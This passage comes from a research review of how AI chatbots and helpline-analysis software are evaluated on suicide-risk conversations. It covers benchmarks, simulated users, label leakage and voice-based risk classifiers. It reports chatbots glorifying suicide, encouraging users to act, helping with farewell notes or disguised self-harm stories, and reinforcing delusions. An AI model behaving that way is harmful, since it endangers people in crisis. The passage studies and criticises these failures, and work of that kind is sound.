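It is unclear whether good replies at these moments kept people in the conversation, because the second forecast includes the texter's answer and the change may come from the texter. The same forecasting model also produces both the pivotal scores and the measured changes. Any forecast that is right more often than chance (this one was right 73% of the time) will tend to move towards the eventual outcome, and its largest moves will probably come where it is most sensitive to wording. *Hanging in the Balance* acknowledges that its results do not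 establish causation and suggests controlled experiments. Apart from the response times, the best independent support is a small check in which one of the researchers judged which of two moments was more pivotal in each of 20 conversations, and matched the program's ranking in 16.

### Why a static test cannot score a question

Suppose an evaluator stops a recorded call just before the counsellor asks about suicide, and has a chatbot write the question instead. The human counsellor said, "You're not thinking of suicide, are you?", and the caller said no. The chatbot writes, "Are you thinking about suicide?" The evaluator can judge that the chatbot's question is better worded, but not whether it would have worked, because the caller's "no" was a reply to the counsellor's question. The rest of the call followed from that reply, so the transcript can't show what the caller would have said to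 the chatbot.

If the test continues with the recorded turns anyway, the chatbot has to respond to a caller who is answering someone else. If the test stops after one reply, it doesn't measure whether the chatbot can respond usefully to the caller's answer. The pivotal score does not solve this problem, because it estimates how a reply might change the outcome without producing the caller's answer. The forecasting model was also trained on conversations with human counsellors, so it may misjudge replies that only a chatbot would write.

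A static test can still usefully check how a chatbot words its questions. An evaluator could count how often it asks about suicide in a way that invites a "no", or asks two questions at once, which makes a single "no" ambiguous. These checks are easy to run and have some support from the clinic studies, though people may react differently to a typed question from a chatbot. Testing how a question affects the answer requires a person or simulated user who can reply.

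For software that labels finished calls, the risk is that the labels are wrong. If the counsellor never asked about suicide, the call does not show that the caller had no suicidal thoughts. A benchmark could mark such calls as "not asked" instead of counting them as negatives, and a supervisor would probably want to see that flag too.

### Reading the counsellor instead of the caller

A caller's answer can depend heavily on the question, which is a reason to show a model both sides of the conversation. But the counsellor's side also contains clues to what the counsellor believes.

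In the psychiatric appointments, psychiatrists asked detailed questions about risk after a yes and changed the subject after a no. A program that read only the psychiatrist's side could often work out the patient's answer from the next question. Tone of voice may give similar clues. *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy*, a study of helpline counsellors' voices, found that counsellors tended to be more empathic towards callers at high risk of suicide. A model could therefore score well by detecting the counsellor's suspicion of risk while learning little about how people in danger talk.

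Researchers have raised this problem with DAIC-WOZ, a widely used set of interviews for testing depression detection. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) describes interviews in which 189 people each talk to Ellie, an animated interviewer whose words a person in another room controls. Her 191 prompts include sympathetic remarks, requests to say more and general questions about matters such as sleep. The depression scores come from a questionnaire that participants fill in about themselves.

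The fixed list of prompts was meant to reduce differences between interviewers, but someone still chooses each prompt and can base that choice on what the participant has just said. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ellie asks a certain follow-up question in 80 of 100 interviews with depressed people and in 20 of 100 interviews with others. If a program predicted depression whenever the question appeared and ignored everything the participant said, its precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.80.

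Several research teams have reported high scores from programs that read both Ellie's prompts and the participants' answers. They argue that the prompts provide context that helps a program find the important parts of an answer. *DAIC-WOZ* (2024), a study named after the dataset, proposes that a bias the interviewer introduced may have inflated these scores. If so, the programs could fail in real interviews without that bias. Both explanations can be true of the same program, and an overall F1 score cannot separate them.

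The dataset's test set also has 47 interviews, too few to settle small differences. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) describes the dataset as noisy and vulnerable to leakage, excludes ten sessions with documented data problems, and does not treat its results as evidence that a system is ready for clinical use.

Leakage could be worse in helpline data. In the Ellie interviews, the depression scores came from the participants' own questionnaires, not from Ellie's operator. At a helpline, the counsellor who chooses the questions often also fills in the form that the label comes from, as in PsyCrisisBench. A counsellor who wrongly decides that a caller is safe will ask fewer questions and record a low risk, and a model that copies this mistake will be scored as correct.

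Deleting the counsellor's turns would remove these clues but also make many answers unintelligible. A better check is to train and test the same kind of model separately on the whole conversation, the caller's turns alone and the counsellor's turns alone. If the model given only the counsellor's turns scores almost as well as the one given the whole conversation, the whole-conversation score is weak evidence that a model can recognise a caller's distress. Even the caller's turns can reveal what the counsellor was doing, since a long run of short answers suggests that the counsellor was working through a list of questions.

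If a helpline only needs to sort calls for its records, a model that uses the counsellor's judgement does no harm and may even sort them more accurately. If the helpline wants to catch what counsellors miss, the model has to work on calls like those of the 52 people whom the crisis centres never assessed. These people were more distressed than the callers who reported no suicidal thoughts, so their words may have contained something to detect. But a model that had learned to look for a counsellor's questions about suicide would have found none in these calls.

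## Multi-turn tests with scripted and simulated users

Testing how well a chatbot asks about suicide requires someone to answer it. Using people in crisis to test a chatbot would be dangerous, so researchers use substitutes. Some have experts write the user's messages in advance, and the chatbot replies to each one. Others use a simulated user, a language model that responds to each of the chatbot's replies.

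Both methods test chatbots that talk to people, so they are of little use to a helpline that wants software to label calls between a caller and a counsellor.

| What the test includes | One fixed message | Fixed user turns | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress that emerges over several messages | No | Yes | Yes |
| The chatbot's own earlier replies | No | Yes | Yes |
| A user who reacts to those replies | No | No | Yes, if the simulation is good |
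| Identical user messages for every chatbot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Response times and voice | No | No | No |

Suppose a script has three messages. A woman writes that she hasn't slept since her marriage ended, then that her children would manage without her, and finally that she has been thinking about ending her life. A chatbot that overlooked the second message has to write its third reply with that mistake already in the conversation. But the woman's third message is the same whether the chatbot has been kind, brushed her off or already asked her about suicide.

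### Fixed messages, new replies

*DistressBench* works this way. Of its 718 clinician-written conversations, 299 have one user message and 419 have several, nearly always three. Only three conversations have more than that. The tested model writes every reply, but only the last one counts towards the score.

The clinicians wrote these messages to fit a preview model's replies, so they may not fit another chatbot's. Before the main test, the researchers checked 18 conversations with four models and required at least 90% of the user's messages to follow plausibly from the chatbot's previous reply, which still allowed up to a tenth to be odd. A mismatch is probably most likely when a chatbot asks an unusually direct question, because the next message may not answer it.

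Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 20 for how much each one matters in that situation. Three LLM judges vote on whether the last reply meets each criterion. The score for the conversation is:

score = Σ (weight × met) / Σ weight

where "met" is 1 if the majority says yes and 0 otherwise. Suppose, with invented criteria, that a reply acknowledges the user's pain (weight 12) and asks whether she is safe now (20), but gives no crisis line (18) and does not mention that the chatbot is not a clinician (5). It scores 32/55, or 58%. A model's overall score is its average across all the conversations, over three runs.

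The best of the 25 models scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. The clinicians' answers scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria while writing. Models rarely moralised or suggested anything harmful. The median model met only 46.0% of the weighted criteria for de-escalation, meaning practical steps to reduce the user's distress.

On average, models scored 68.5% on multi-turn conversations and 74.2% on single-turn ones. *DistressBench* rightly does not conclude from this gap that chatbots get worse as a conversation goes on. The two groups contain different conversations, and the longer ones may be harder or have more demanding criteria.

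The scoring rule may matter even more. A chatbot that gives the crisis line in its first reply and helps the user call a friend in its third gets no credit for the crisis line. The researchers justify the rule by saying that users experience the reply they actually receive, but users receive all three replies.

They also tried giving the chatbot credit for what it had done in any of its replies. On 41 multi-turn conversations, this changed 193 of 1,500 judgements from "not met" to "met" and 9 the other way, a net gain of about 12 percentage points. That is twice the gap, so the multi-turn conversations might well have scored higher under this rule. But this rule is too generous, because it gives a model three chances to meet each criterion instead of one. Clinicians' labels matched the last-reply rule much better, but the researchers had told them to grade the last reply.

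A fairer comparison would give models the same disclosure twice, once in a single message and once spread over three.

### What the 35.3% gap contains

The gap between recognising a crisis and taking every specified action was 35.3% overall, ranging from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest.

The researchers examined 200 of the conversations that fell into this gap. In 94.5% of them, the chatbot encouraged the user to contact a crisis line, a professional or someone they trusted, and in 77% it named a crisis line or emergency service. In 5.5% it offered no route to human help, which would be about 2% of all the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis, if the sample is representative. The other failures were mostly incomplete or generic advice, such as suggesting "a professional" when the clinician wanted a particular service. In about a fifth of the multi-turn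 conversations, the chatbot had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of its last reply.

Most models seem able to do what the criteria ask. The researchers showed 22 of them pairs of replies, one that met a criterion the model had failed and one that did not. About 85% of the lost marks were on criteria that a model could apply correctly when it saw them, but it had not preferred the reply that met them when it didn't. In many cases, the models' explanations gave reasons for the omission. Developers and clinicians may therefore disagree about what a good reply contains, which more testing cannot settle.

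Longer replies also tend to meet more criteria and so score higher. The top-scoring model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words in its last reply, compared with 320 for the typical model. After a rough adjustment for length, it fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment is probably too harsh, because a safety plan takes up space. But the more successful counsellors in Althoff and colleagues' study answered a texter's opening in about 16 words, and someone in acute distress may not read a 747-word reply.

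The limits of a scripted user are clearest when the model doesn't reply. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned an empty last reply in up to 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a filter somewhere between the model and the researchers. The filter blocked 34% of replies when the user's distress was escalating, but fewer than 1% when the user was planning suicide. A scripted user sends the next message even after an empty reply, whereas a real person might write again, give up or ring someone else.

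OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, released in September 2026, seems to belong with the scripted tests because, like DistressBench, it has a fixed set of conversations with marking criteria. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than 80 licensed experts helped to develop it, and it covers emergencies as well as everyday stress, difficult relationships and worries about someone else. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news item, reports 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, with 5,262 weighted criteria. That is about four criteria per conversation, compared with nearly ten in DistressBench. Because MentalHealthBench covers so much besides crises, a model could score well overall while handling emergencies badly, and a helpline should look at the emergency results separately.

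### A user who reacts

VERA-MH replaces the script with a simulated user. Clinicians wrote ten profiles that differ in age, background, symptoms, suicide risk and how openly the person talks about it. A language model plays each profile in conversation with the chatbot, and an LLM judge rates the chatbot on five aspects of safety.

On each aspect, the chatbot is rated on the worst thing it does. It gets the lowest rating for confirming risk if it never asks about suicide when there are signs of risk, or if it asks in a way that "pulls for negative responses". The test can therefore penalise the kind of wording that psychiatrists often used in the clinic studies, even if the simulated user answers honestly. VERA-MH also marks down help that is too long or badly organised for the user to take in, which DistressBench does not do directly.

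Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested how reliable the ratings are. They generated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns, using GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as the chatbot for 30 each. Three clinicians independently rated each conversation, from a group of six at Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. The LLM judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81.

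A majority view contains less noise than one person's ratings, so the judge was not necessarily more reliable than the clinicians. Agreement of 0.77 is good for such a difficult subject, and far better than the near-chance agreement DistressBench found when clinicians rated single replies. VERA-MH gives its raters 30 specific items to look for, which probably helps them agree.

These figures show that clinicians and software can agree about what a chatbot did in a simulated conversation, but not that the chatbot would do the same with a real person.

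In both VERA-MH and DistressBench, models are better at recognising a crisis than at acting on it. *DistressBench* cites a study that applied VERA-MH to ten general-purpose models. The models did best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding the user to human care. The two tests have different users, criteria and judges, so the gap is unlikely to come from the scripts alone. Both may still call for more specific guidance than some developers think a chatbot should give.

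K-Bench also uses simulated patients, which Vowels and colleagues based on accounts from people with experience of mental health problems. A panel of ten clinicians, researchers, developers and former patients advised on the design and decided that the test should cover the whole conversation as well as crisis detection. Models scored far higher on clinical judgement than on exploring risk.

### Obvious crises and disguised ones

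In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger evaluation. It covered more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each, between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of AI systems released from May 2024 to July 2026. The simulated users were experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

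Newer models did much better when the crisis was obvious. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped the user reach another person. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Because the same simulated users talked to every model, differences between users cannot explain the improvement. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, so it is less clear how they behaved in the apps most people used.

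The remaining problems tended to arise when a user presented the situation as a task. Recent models still helped with stories whose details suggested they were about the user's own suicide, and occasionally with farewell notes. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, said in Axios' *Study* (2026) that models "aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task".

*Between Help and Harm* had already found this weakness with single messages, where models did worse when a message only hinted at risk or asked for information. Transluce's results show that it persists in newer models when they have more context.

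A gentle refusal is not obviously right either. Some people write about suicide to cope with it, and a chatbot that refuses may end the only conversation they are having about it. A counsellor would ask what the story was about. A simulated user can answer that question, so the test can distinguish a chatbot that asks from one that complies or refuses, if the judges check whether it asked.

### Companion apps over 20 turns

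A simulated user can also talk to a finished app, which includes the app's own instructions and filters. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or confidant. The study, by a Singapore government agency and the research organisation FAR.AI, compares Replika and three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a bully and a therapist) with four general-purpose chatbots.

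The researchers wrote six personas, from a teenage boy to an elderly person, each in two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with a plan. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, played the user. The dataset has 960 conversations of 20 turns, ten for each combination of persona, version and chatbot. GPT-5.4 then labelled every turn, marking harmful behaviour with "red flags" such as minimising the user's distress, encouraging harmful action or taking the place of professional care.

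The companion apps averaged 15.1 red flags per conversation and the general chatbots 5.0. The general chatbots varied widely: Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, about as many as the best companion app, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. Nearly half of GPT-5.5's and Claude's conversations still contained at least one flag, which Liao and colleagues attribute to isolated misjudgements. When the user had a plan, the companion apps were also considerably more likely to glorify suicide or encourage the user to act.

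The difference between about 15 flags and one or two is too large for small labelling errors to explain. The exact figures are less reliable. Six experts reviewed the label definitions and mostly approved of them, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. GPT-5.4 also judged GPT-5.5, a model from the same developer, and may have favoured it. DistressBench checked its own judges for this kind of favouritism and found none, which is reassuring but doesn't rule it out for a different judge.

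The overall rating for recognising risk is also lenient. A chatbot that fully recognises the risk in 3 of 20 messages and misses it in the other 17 can still be rated "partially recognised".

Liao and colleagues chose 20 turns because, in pilot tests of 10 to 30 turns, most conversations had converged by about turn 15. This may reflect the simulated user more than the apps, since a model working from a short profile can run out of new things to say, whereas a person comes back the next day with something new. Twenty turns is enough to show how an app responds to a disclosure, but not to show how it affects someone who talks to it every evening for a month.

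### More turns, more chances to fail

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of conversation length more directly in *CompanionSafe*. They wrote 1,300 situations, each with a user, a companion character and a harm to test for, and ran them at one, three, five and seven turns. Self-harm is only one of the 13 kinds of harm, which also include manipulation and control, so the results are not specific to crises. The table gives the share of conversations in which the chatbot did something unsafe, for five of the ten models.

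| Model | One turn | Seven turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 57.9% |
| Average of all ten | 9.8% | 28.1% |

This comparison uses the same situations at each length, so it avoids the main problem with DistressBench's two groups. In 84% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, the first unsafe reply came after the first turn, so a single-turn test would have missed those failures.

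Still, a longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to fail, even if its responses never get worse. If GPT-4o mini had the same independent 16.9% chance of failing at every turn, it would fail at least once in 1 − 0.831⁷, or 73%, of seven-turn conversations. Its actual rate was 50%. By the same calculation, only MiniMax-M3 failed more often than expected, and only slightly. Failures are not independent, since some situations are much harder than others, so the calculation cannot rule out deterioration, but the rising percentages are not evidence of it either.

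This distinction may not matter much to the person using the chatbot, because one reply that encourages her to act is dangerous whether it comes from gradual deterioration or bad luck. It matters more to a developer, who might limit the length of conversations if replies deteriorate over time but would need to improve every reply if the cause is bad luck.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

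All these results depend on simulated users reacting roughly as people would, and there is only limited evidence that they do. Clinicians in the VERA-MH study rated how realistic each simulated user was, both as someone with mental health problems and in how they communicated. Bentley and colleagues describe these ratings as mixed, and say the same about whether the users showed the level of risk and openness specified in their profiles. In one of the 90 conversations, the model simulating the user refused to play the role.

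The openness result is particularly worrying because a profile of someone who hides suicidal thoughts is meant to test whether a chatbot can notice hints and ask about them. If the model playing this person reveals the thoughts as soon as the chatbot shows some sympathy, the chatbot only has to respond to a plain statement, which is easier.

The wording of questions poses a similar problem. In McCabe and colleagues' emergency department study, patients disclosed thoughts or plans of self-harm far more often after questions that invited a yes than after other questions. A simulated user whose instructions describe it as suicidal might say so however the chatbot asks, in which case its replies wouldn't show whether the chatbot had asked well. Researchers could easily check this by asking the same simulated user both kinds of question a few hundred times.

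A simulated user's fluency can also make the chatbot's task easier. Language models tend to write complete, well-organised messages, while people in crisis may write fragments, contradict themselves or answer a different question. A simulated user who describes her feelings in a clear paragraph gives the chatbot much more information. To avoid this, DistressBench asks its clinicians for imperfect syntax and non-clinical wording. Liao and colleagues gave their personas local languages and Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English.

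Simulated users also stay in conversations longer than real users do. The companion-app dataset keeps only completed conversations, so every user in it stays for all 20 turns. Real texters drop out, sometimes after one poor reply. A chatbot that starts badly and recovers by the tenth turn may get a respectable score in a simulation, even though many real users would have left before then.

Some simulated users can't react to the chatbot as much as they seem to. In the companion-app study, each persona includes instructions for how the crisis should escalate. If the model playing the user follows them closely, the user becomes more desperate however well the chatbot responds. The conversations can then show how an app behaves as danger rises, but not whether the app raised or lowered it. Prescribing the escalation makes sense for comparing apps under similar conditions, but it gives up much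 of the advantage that simulated users have over a script.

Tests that push a chatbot to fail have the opposite problem, as they would exaggerate how often an ordinary user meets its weaknesses. *CompanionSafe* instructs its simulated user to put pressure on the chatbot, and gives the role to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had drawn the most failures of the models tried. In a similar supplement to DistressBench, human testers deliberately tried to lead one model astray over about 40 exchanges, and 18 of the 20 conversations contained a serious fault. Such tests are still useful for finding weaknesses.

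Gong and colleagues found steady improvement more often in conversations where one model wrote both sides than in real Crisis Text Line conversations. The conversations might be less tidy if a model wrote one message at a time in response to another system, but researchers would have to measure that.

Transluce has probably gone furthest in trying to make its simulated users realistic. It improved them using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, and checked them with human labelling and automated tests. But people who type to a chatbot may differ from people who ring a helpline, so a simulation that is realistic for one group may be wrong for the other.

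### Ranking models and estimating harm

An unrealistic simulation can still be useful for choosing between models. If a simulated user is too open, every chatbot will look better than it should, but the best one may still come first. Estimating how many people a chatbot will harm is more demanding:

harm rate = Σ (share of real users of each kind × failure rate with that kind)

To estimate how often real conversations go wrong, an evaluator needs accurate failure rates for each kind of user and needs to know how common each kind is. The tests described here are not designed to measure how common each kind is. Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases, so its failure rates of 2% to 36% are not estimates of how often real conversations about delusions or mania go wrong.

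There is some evidence that model rankings change less than the scores behind them. In *CompanionSafe*, the average failure rate nearly tripled when conversations went from one turn to seven, but the ten models stayed in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.88 calculated from the published rates (1 would mean an identical order). When *DistressBench* replaced all three judges, the median model's score fell from 71.4% to 66.6%, but the rank correlation was 0.996.

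But a ranking can change if models have different weaknesses. MiniMax-M3 was second safest at one turn and fifth at seven. With invented failure rates for two chatbots, the effect of an overly open simulated user could look like this:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails when the user is open about suicide | 1% | 5% |
| Fails when the user only hints at it | 30% | 15% |
| Overall, if 90% of users are open | 3.9% | 6.0% |
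| Overall, if 50% of users are open | 15.5% | 10.0% |

A test in which nearly all simulated users are open about their thoughts would favour A, but B would be safer if half of real users only hinted at theirs. This concern is realistic because Transluce found that models had improved most in obvious crises. An evaluator can reduce the risk by reporting results separately for open and guarded users, and by repeating the test with different models in the user's role, as Bentley and colleagues did with three. If the ranking changes with the simulator, it reflects the simulator as well as the chatbots.

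Small differences in rank mean little, since only 11 of the 24 gaps between neighbouring models in DistressBench were statistically significant. A helpline comparing two mid-ranked models would do better to look at what each one gets wrong.

Even a perfectly realistic simulation would need very many conversations to detect rare harms. If a chatbot does nothing dangerous in n conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Transluce's evaluation averages about 650 conversations per model version, so a version that did nothing dangerous in the test could still have a failure rate of about 0.46%. According to Bentley and colleagues, OpenAI has reported that roughly 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. If each had one such conversation, that failure rate would mean about 5,500 dangerous conversations a week.

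## What a caller's voice adds to the words

Simulated users type their messages, but many people speak to a helpline. A recording may hold information about risk that the transcript lacks, which could help software that assesses calls between a caller and a counsellor. A fair test of this gives the same model the same calls with and without the voice, and checks whether the voice improves its answers. Showing that high-risk callers sound different is not enough, because their words may already reveal the danger.

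Comparing a model given recordings with one given transcripts is a weaker test of what a caller's voice adds. Recordings also contain the words, so the result depends partly on how well each model processes language.

### What software measures in a voice

Most voice studies start with measures like these:

| Measure | What it describes | What happens to it in a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental frequency | How fast the vocal folds vibrate, which we hear as pitch | Lost |
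| Jitter and shimmer | Small irregularities from one vibration to the next, in timing (jitter) and strength (shimmer) | Lost |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | How clear the voice is, as opposed to hoarse or breathy | Lost |
| Loudness | How strong the sound is | Lost |
| Speech rate and pauses | How fast the caller talks and how long she stays silent | Lost unless the words have timestamps |
| Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) | A compact summary of how sound energy is spread across low and high frequencies | Lost, apart from what they reveal about the words |

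Sobs and sighs usually disappear as well, or the software mistakes them for words.

*Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment* (Marie, Machart and colleagues, 2025) reviews 33 studies. It starts from earlier research on depression, which found that people with depression tended to speak more slowly and in a lower, flatter voice, with more jitter and shimmer and a lower harmonics-to-noise ratio.

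The vocal signs of suicide risk are less consistent. In one study where people read a text aloud, those at risk had a lower pitch than the others. In a study of adolescents, those at risk had a much higher pitch, averaging 221 hertz compared with 151. That 70-hertz gap is close to the usual difference between women's and men's voices, so the groups may have differed in more than risk. Another study found signs of agitation in the voices of men at risk, but less expressive speech in women at risk.

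So a program has to learn from examples instead of checking for one kind of voice, and those examples are scarce. The median study in the review had 67 participants, and only three of the 33 studies were of helpline callers.

A transcript can capture some of what the voice conveys if the counsellor mentions it, for example by saying "I can hear that you're crying." But the transcript may be least accurate for the callers in most distress. Song, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Affective and Cognitive Distortions-Aided Suicide Risk Prediction for Long-Form Speech*, a study of the Beijing hotline, that background noise, overlapping speech and recognition errors can distort what a model learns from the text, especially in long and emotionally intense calls.

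### Writing the voice into the transcript

The closest thing to a fair test on helpline calls is *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs*. It uses 154 calls to a Chinese hotline, about 100 hours in total. Two senior assessors sorted them into no crisis (55 calls), low crisis (42) and medium-to-high crisis (57). The system has four steps:

1. Speech recognition software turns the recording into text.
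2. A speech language model, Step-Audio-R1, listens to the recording and describes in words how the caller sounds.
3. The program inserts each description beside the words it belongs to.
4. A text model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the result and chooses one of the three crisis levels.

In the study's example, a caller says they were forced to move out of the school dorm, which could read as neutral on paper. The added note describes a trembling, quiet voice, sobbing, and a tone that is more sad than anxious.

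Since 154 calls are very few for training a model, the researchers cut them into more than 900 five-minute pieces. Each piece kept the label of the whole call, even if nothing alarming happened in that piece. In testing, the model labelled each piece, and the majority label became the label for the whole call.

The model also learned to justify each label in writing, based on a triage form that rates the caller's emotions, behaviour and thinking. A larger language model was given the correct labels and wrote the justifications used as training examples.

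The researchers divided the calls into five groups, or folds, and kept all the pieces of each call together. They trained the model on four folds and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every call once. The table gives the macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three levels with equal weight.

| System | Macro F1 | Standard deviation across folds |
|---|---|---|
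| Full system, with voice descriptions | 0.802 | 0.062 |
| Without the justifications | 0.785 | 0.075 |
| Without the voice descriptions | 0.761 | 0.088 |
| With numerical emotion features instead of descriptions | 0.760 | 0.065 |
| Without cutting calls into pieces | 0.702 | 0.105 |
| Speech language model trained on the audio | 0.551 | 0.079 |
| Acoustic features alone | 0.471 | 0.062 |
| Untrained language model, with voice descriptions | 0.371 | not given |

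The voice descriptions raised the score by 0.041, less than the spread between folds. Accuracy also rose, from 0.764 to 0.805, or about six more calls right out of 154.

The spread is only a rough guide because both versions were tested on the same calls, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many calls they disagreed on. Six extra calls would be fairly good evidence if the versions disagreed on only those six. If they disagreed on 20, with the version with descriptions right on 13 and the other right on 7, the evidence would be weaker, because 20 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The study doesn't report the disagreements or the scores for each fold, and it used a single random seed to train each version, so the gain could be luck.

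Even if the gain is real, it may not come from the voice. Step-Audio-R1 processes the caller's words as well as the sound, so when it writes that she is sad and helpless, it may be summarising what she said. The text model would then be benefiting from another model's interpretation of the words. The numerical emotion features, which come from a model built to recognise emotion in speech, gave no improvement. The researchers suggest that they had too few calls to teach the text model how to use these numbers. That is plausible, but the result is also consistent with the gain coming from the words. One test would be to have Step-Audio-R1 write its notes from the transcript alone and see whether the gain remains.

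The version without descriptions may also have been at a disadvantage, because the justifications refer to sounds such as sobbing. It may have been learning to cite evidence that was missing from its input.

The text model without descriptions scored 0.761, while the speech language model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, scored only 0.551, even though it had the same training scheme and its audio input included both the words and the voice. The recordings contain at least as much information as the transcripts, so this speech model probably used the audio poorly or needed more examples. The result is therefore evidence about which kind of system to build with 154 calls, and a newer speech model might do better.

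The acoustic features were somewhat informative. A program that used only measurements of the caller's voice chose the right level about 49% of the time, compared with 37% for always choosing the most common level. But training mattered much more than voice. The untrained language model scored only 0.371, even though it had the voice descriptions and was far larger than Qwen2.5-7B. Cutting the calls into pieces improved results more than twice as much as adding the voice descriptions did.

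### Was mood hard because the voice was missing?

Models in PsyCrisisBench did worst at judging from a transcript whether a caller's mood was depressed or normal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested with prompting alone, had an F1 score of 0.709 with four example calls and 0.654 without them. The two hotline operators who read the transcripts scored 0.729. A program that always answered "depressed" would score 0.60, because 233 of the 540 callers had that label.

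Deng and colleagues give two likely reasons. The first is that mood often shows in the voice, which transcription removes. The second is that the hotline uses a strict psychiatric definition of depression, while language models may apply the word to anyone who is sad, as people do in ordinary conversation.

The training experiment strongly supports the second explanation. Before training, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.607 on mood, about the same as always answering "depressed". After training on 520 of the hotline's transcripts from the previous year, it scored 0.805, well above the operators. The model received no audio, so the text must have contained the information it needed to improve.

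The label counts also suggest a strict definition of depression. Of the 540 callers, 305 had reported suicidal ideation, but only 233 were labeled depressed, so at least 72 people who had thought of suicide or self-harm were labeled "normal". The questionnaire itself does not let operators rate such callers as normal, so the two-way label probably groups mild depression with normal mood. A model that has not been given this rule would reasonably label many of these callers depressed. Examples help to correct this mistake, which may be why they significantly improved 36 of 38 models on mood but only 8 on suicide plans.

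The voice may still matter. A score of 0.805 leaves many callers misclassified, and hearing them might help with some. The definition of depression also explains the operators' result less well, since they presumably knew how their own hotline rates it. They may have needed to hear the callers, or lost concentration over 270 long transcripts. But the prompted models' low scores are poor evidence of how much the voice matters, because a few hundred labelled transcripts fixed most of the problem.

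### Classifying calls by sound

Other researchers have trained programs on the sound of helpline calls. *Using Voice Biomarkers to Classify Suicide Risk in Adult Telehealth Callers* (Iyer, Nedeljkovic and Meyer, 2022) used calls from Australia. *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers* (Su, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used calls to a hotline in northwest China. *Deep Learning-Based Feature Fusion for Emotion Analysis and Suicide Risk Differentiation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained at the Beijing hotline to recognise negative emotion.

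| Study | Calls or callers | What the label records | How training and test calls were separated | Result from sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues | 281 | Imminent or low risk | One caller held out at a time | 99.85% of 40-millisecond slices correct |
| Su and colleagues | 164 | High or low risk | A fifth of the calls held out | Accuracy 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues | 105 | Negative emotion in each segment | 21 callers held out | F1 0.79 |
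| Song and colleagues | 1,494 | Suicidal act within 12 months | Five folds, split by caller | F1 0.67 to 0.71 |

The first two studies cannot show that the voice adds anything to the words, because the words largely determined the labels. In the Australian study, callers at imminent risk had said yes to questions about suicidal thoughts, a plan and available means. In the study from northwest China, callers with suicidal thoughts but no plan counted as low risk. Callers counted as high risk if they had a plan and were carrying it out or preparing to act within 72 hours, or if they had recently attempted suicide. A reader could apply these rules to the transcripts, so a voice program could at best recover what the callers had already said.

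Both teams also left out the difficult calls. Iyer and colleagues removed 236 calls of moderate risk. Su and colleagues started with 525 calls and kept the 164 in which the caller's risk was clear and two raters agreed on it. Clean labels make sense in an early study, but a counsellor is most likely to need help from tone when the caller's words are ambiguous.

The near-perfect Australian result is hard to believe. A 40-millisecond slice is shorter than most syllables, and it seems unlikely that nearly every slice would reveal whether the speaker intends to die. All 700 misclassified slices came from one caller, so the result amounts to classifying 280 of 281 callers correctly. Yet in a separate analysis of the same recordings, the voice measures explained only 12% of the variation in risk between segments of speech.

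Several choices could have raised the score. The researchers set the cut-off between low and imminent risk using the results for the held-out callers, and they seem to have selected their voice measures using all the calls. Also, 15 of the 77 imminent-risk calls came from an emergency line rather than the helpline, and no other calls did, so a program could identify those 15 by recognising how an emergency line sounds. These problems don't seem enough to explain a score of 280 out of 281, but the result needs repeating on new calls before a helpline relies on it.

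The one caller the program missed had rung the emergency line during an apparent suicide attempt. This person spoke at a slow to normal pace, showed little emotion and answered every question, much as many low-risk callers do. Iyer and colleagues worry that the program might miss others in the middle of an attempt, and suggest also analysing what callers say.

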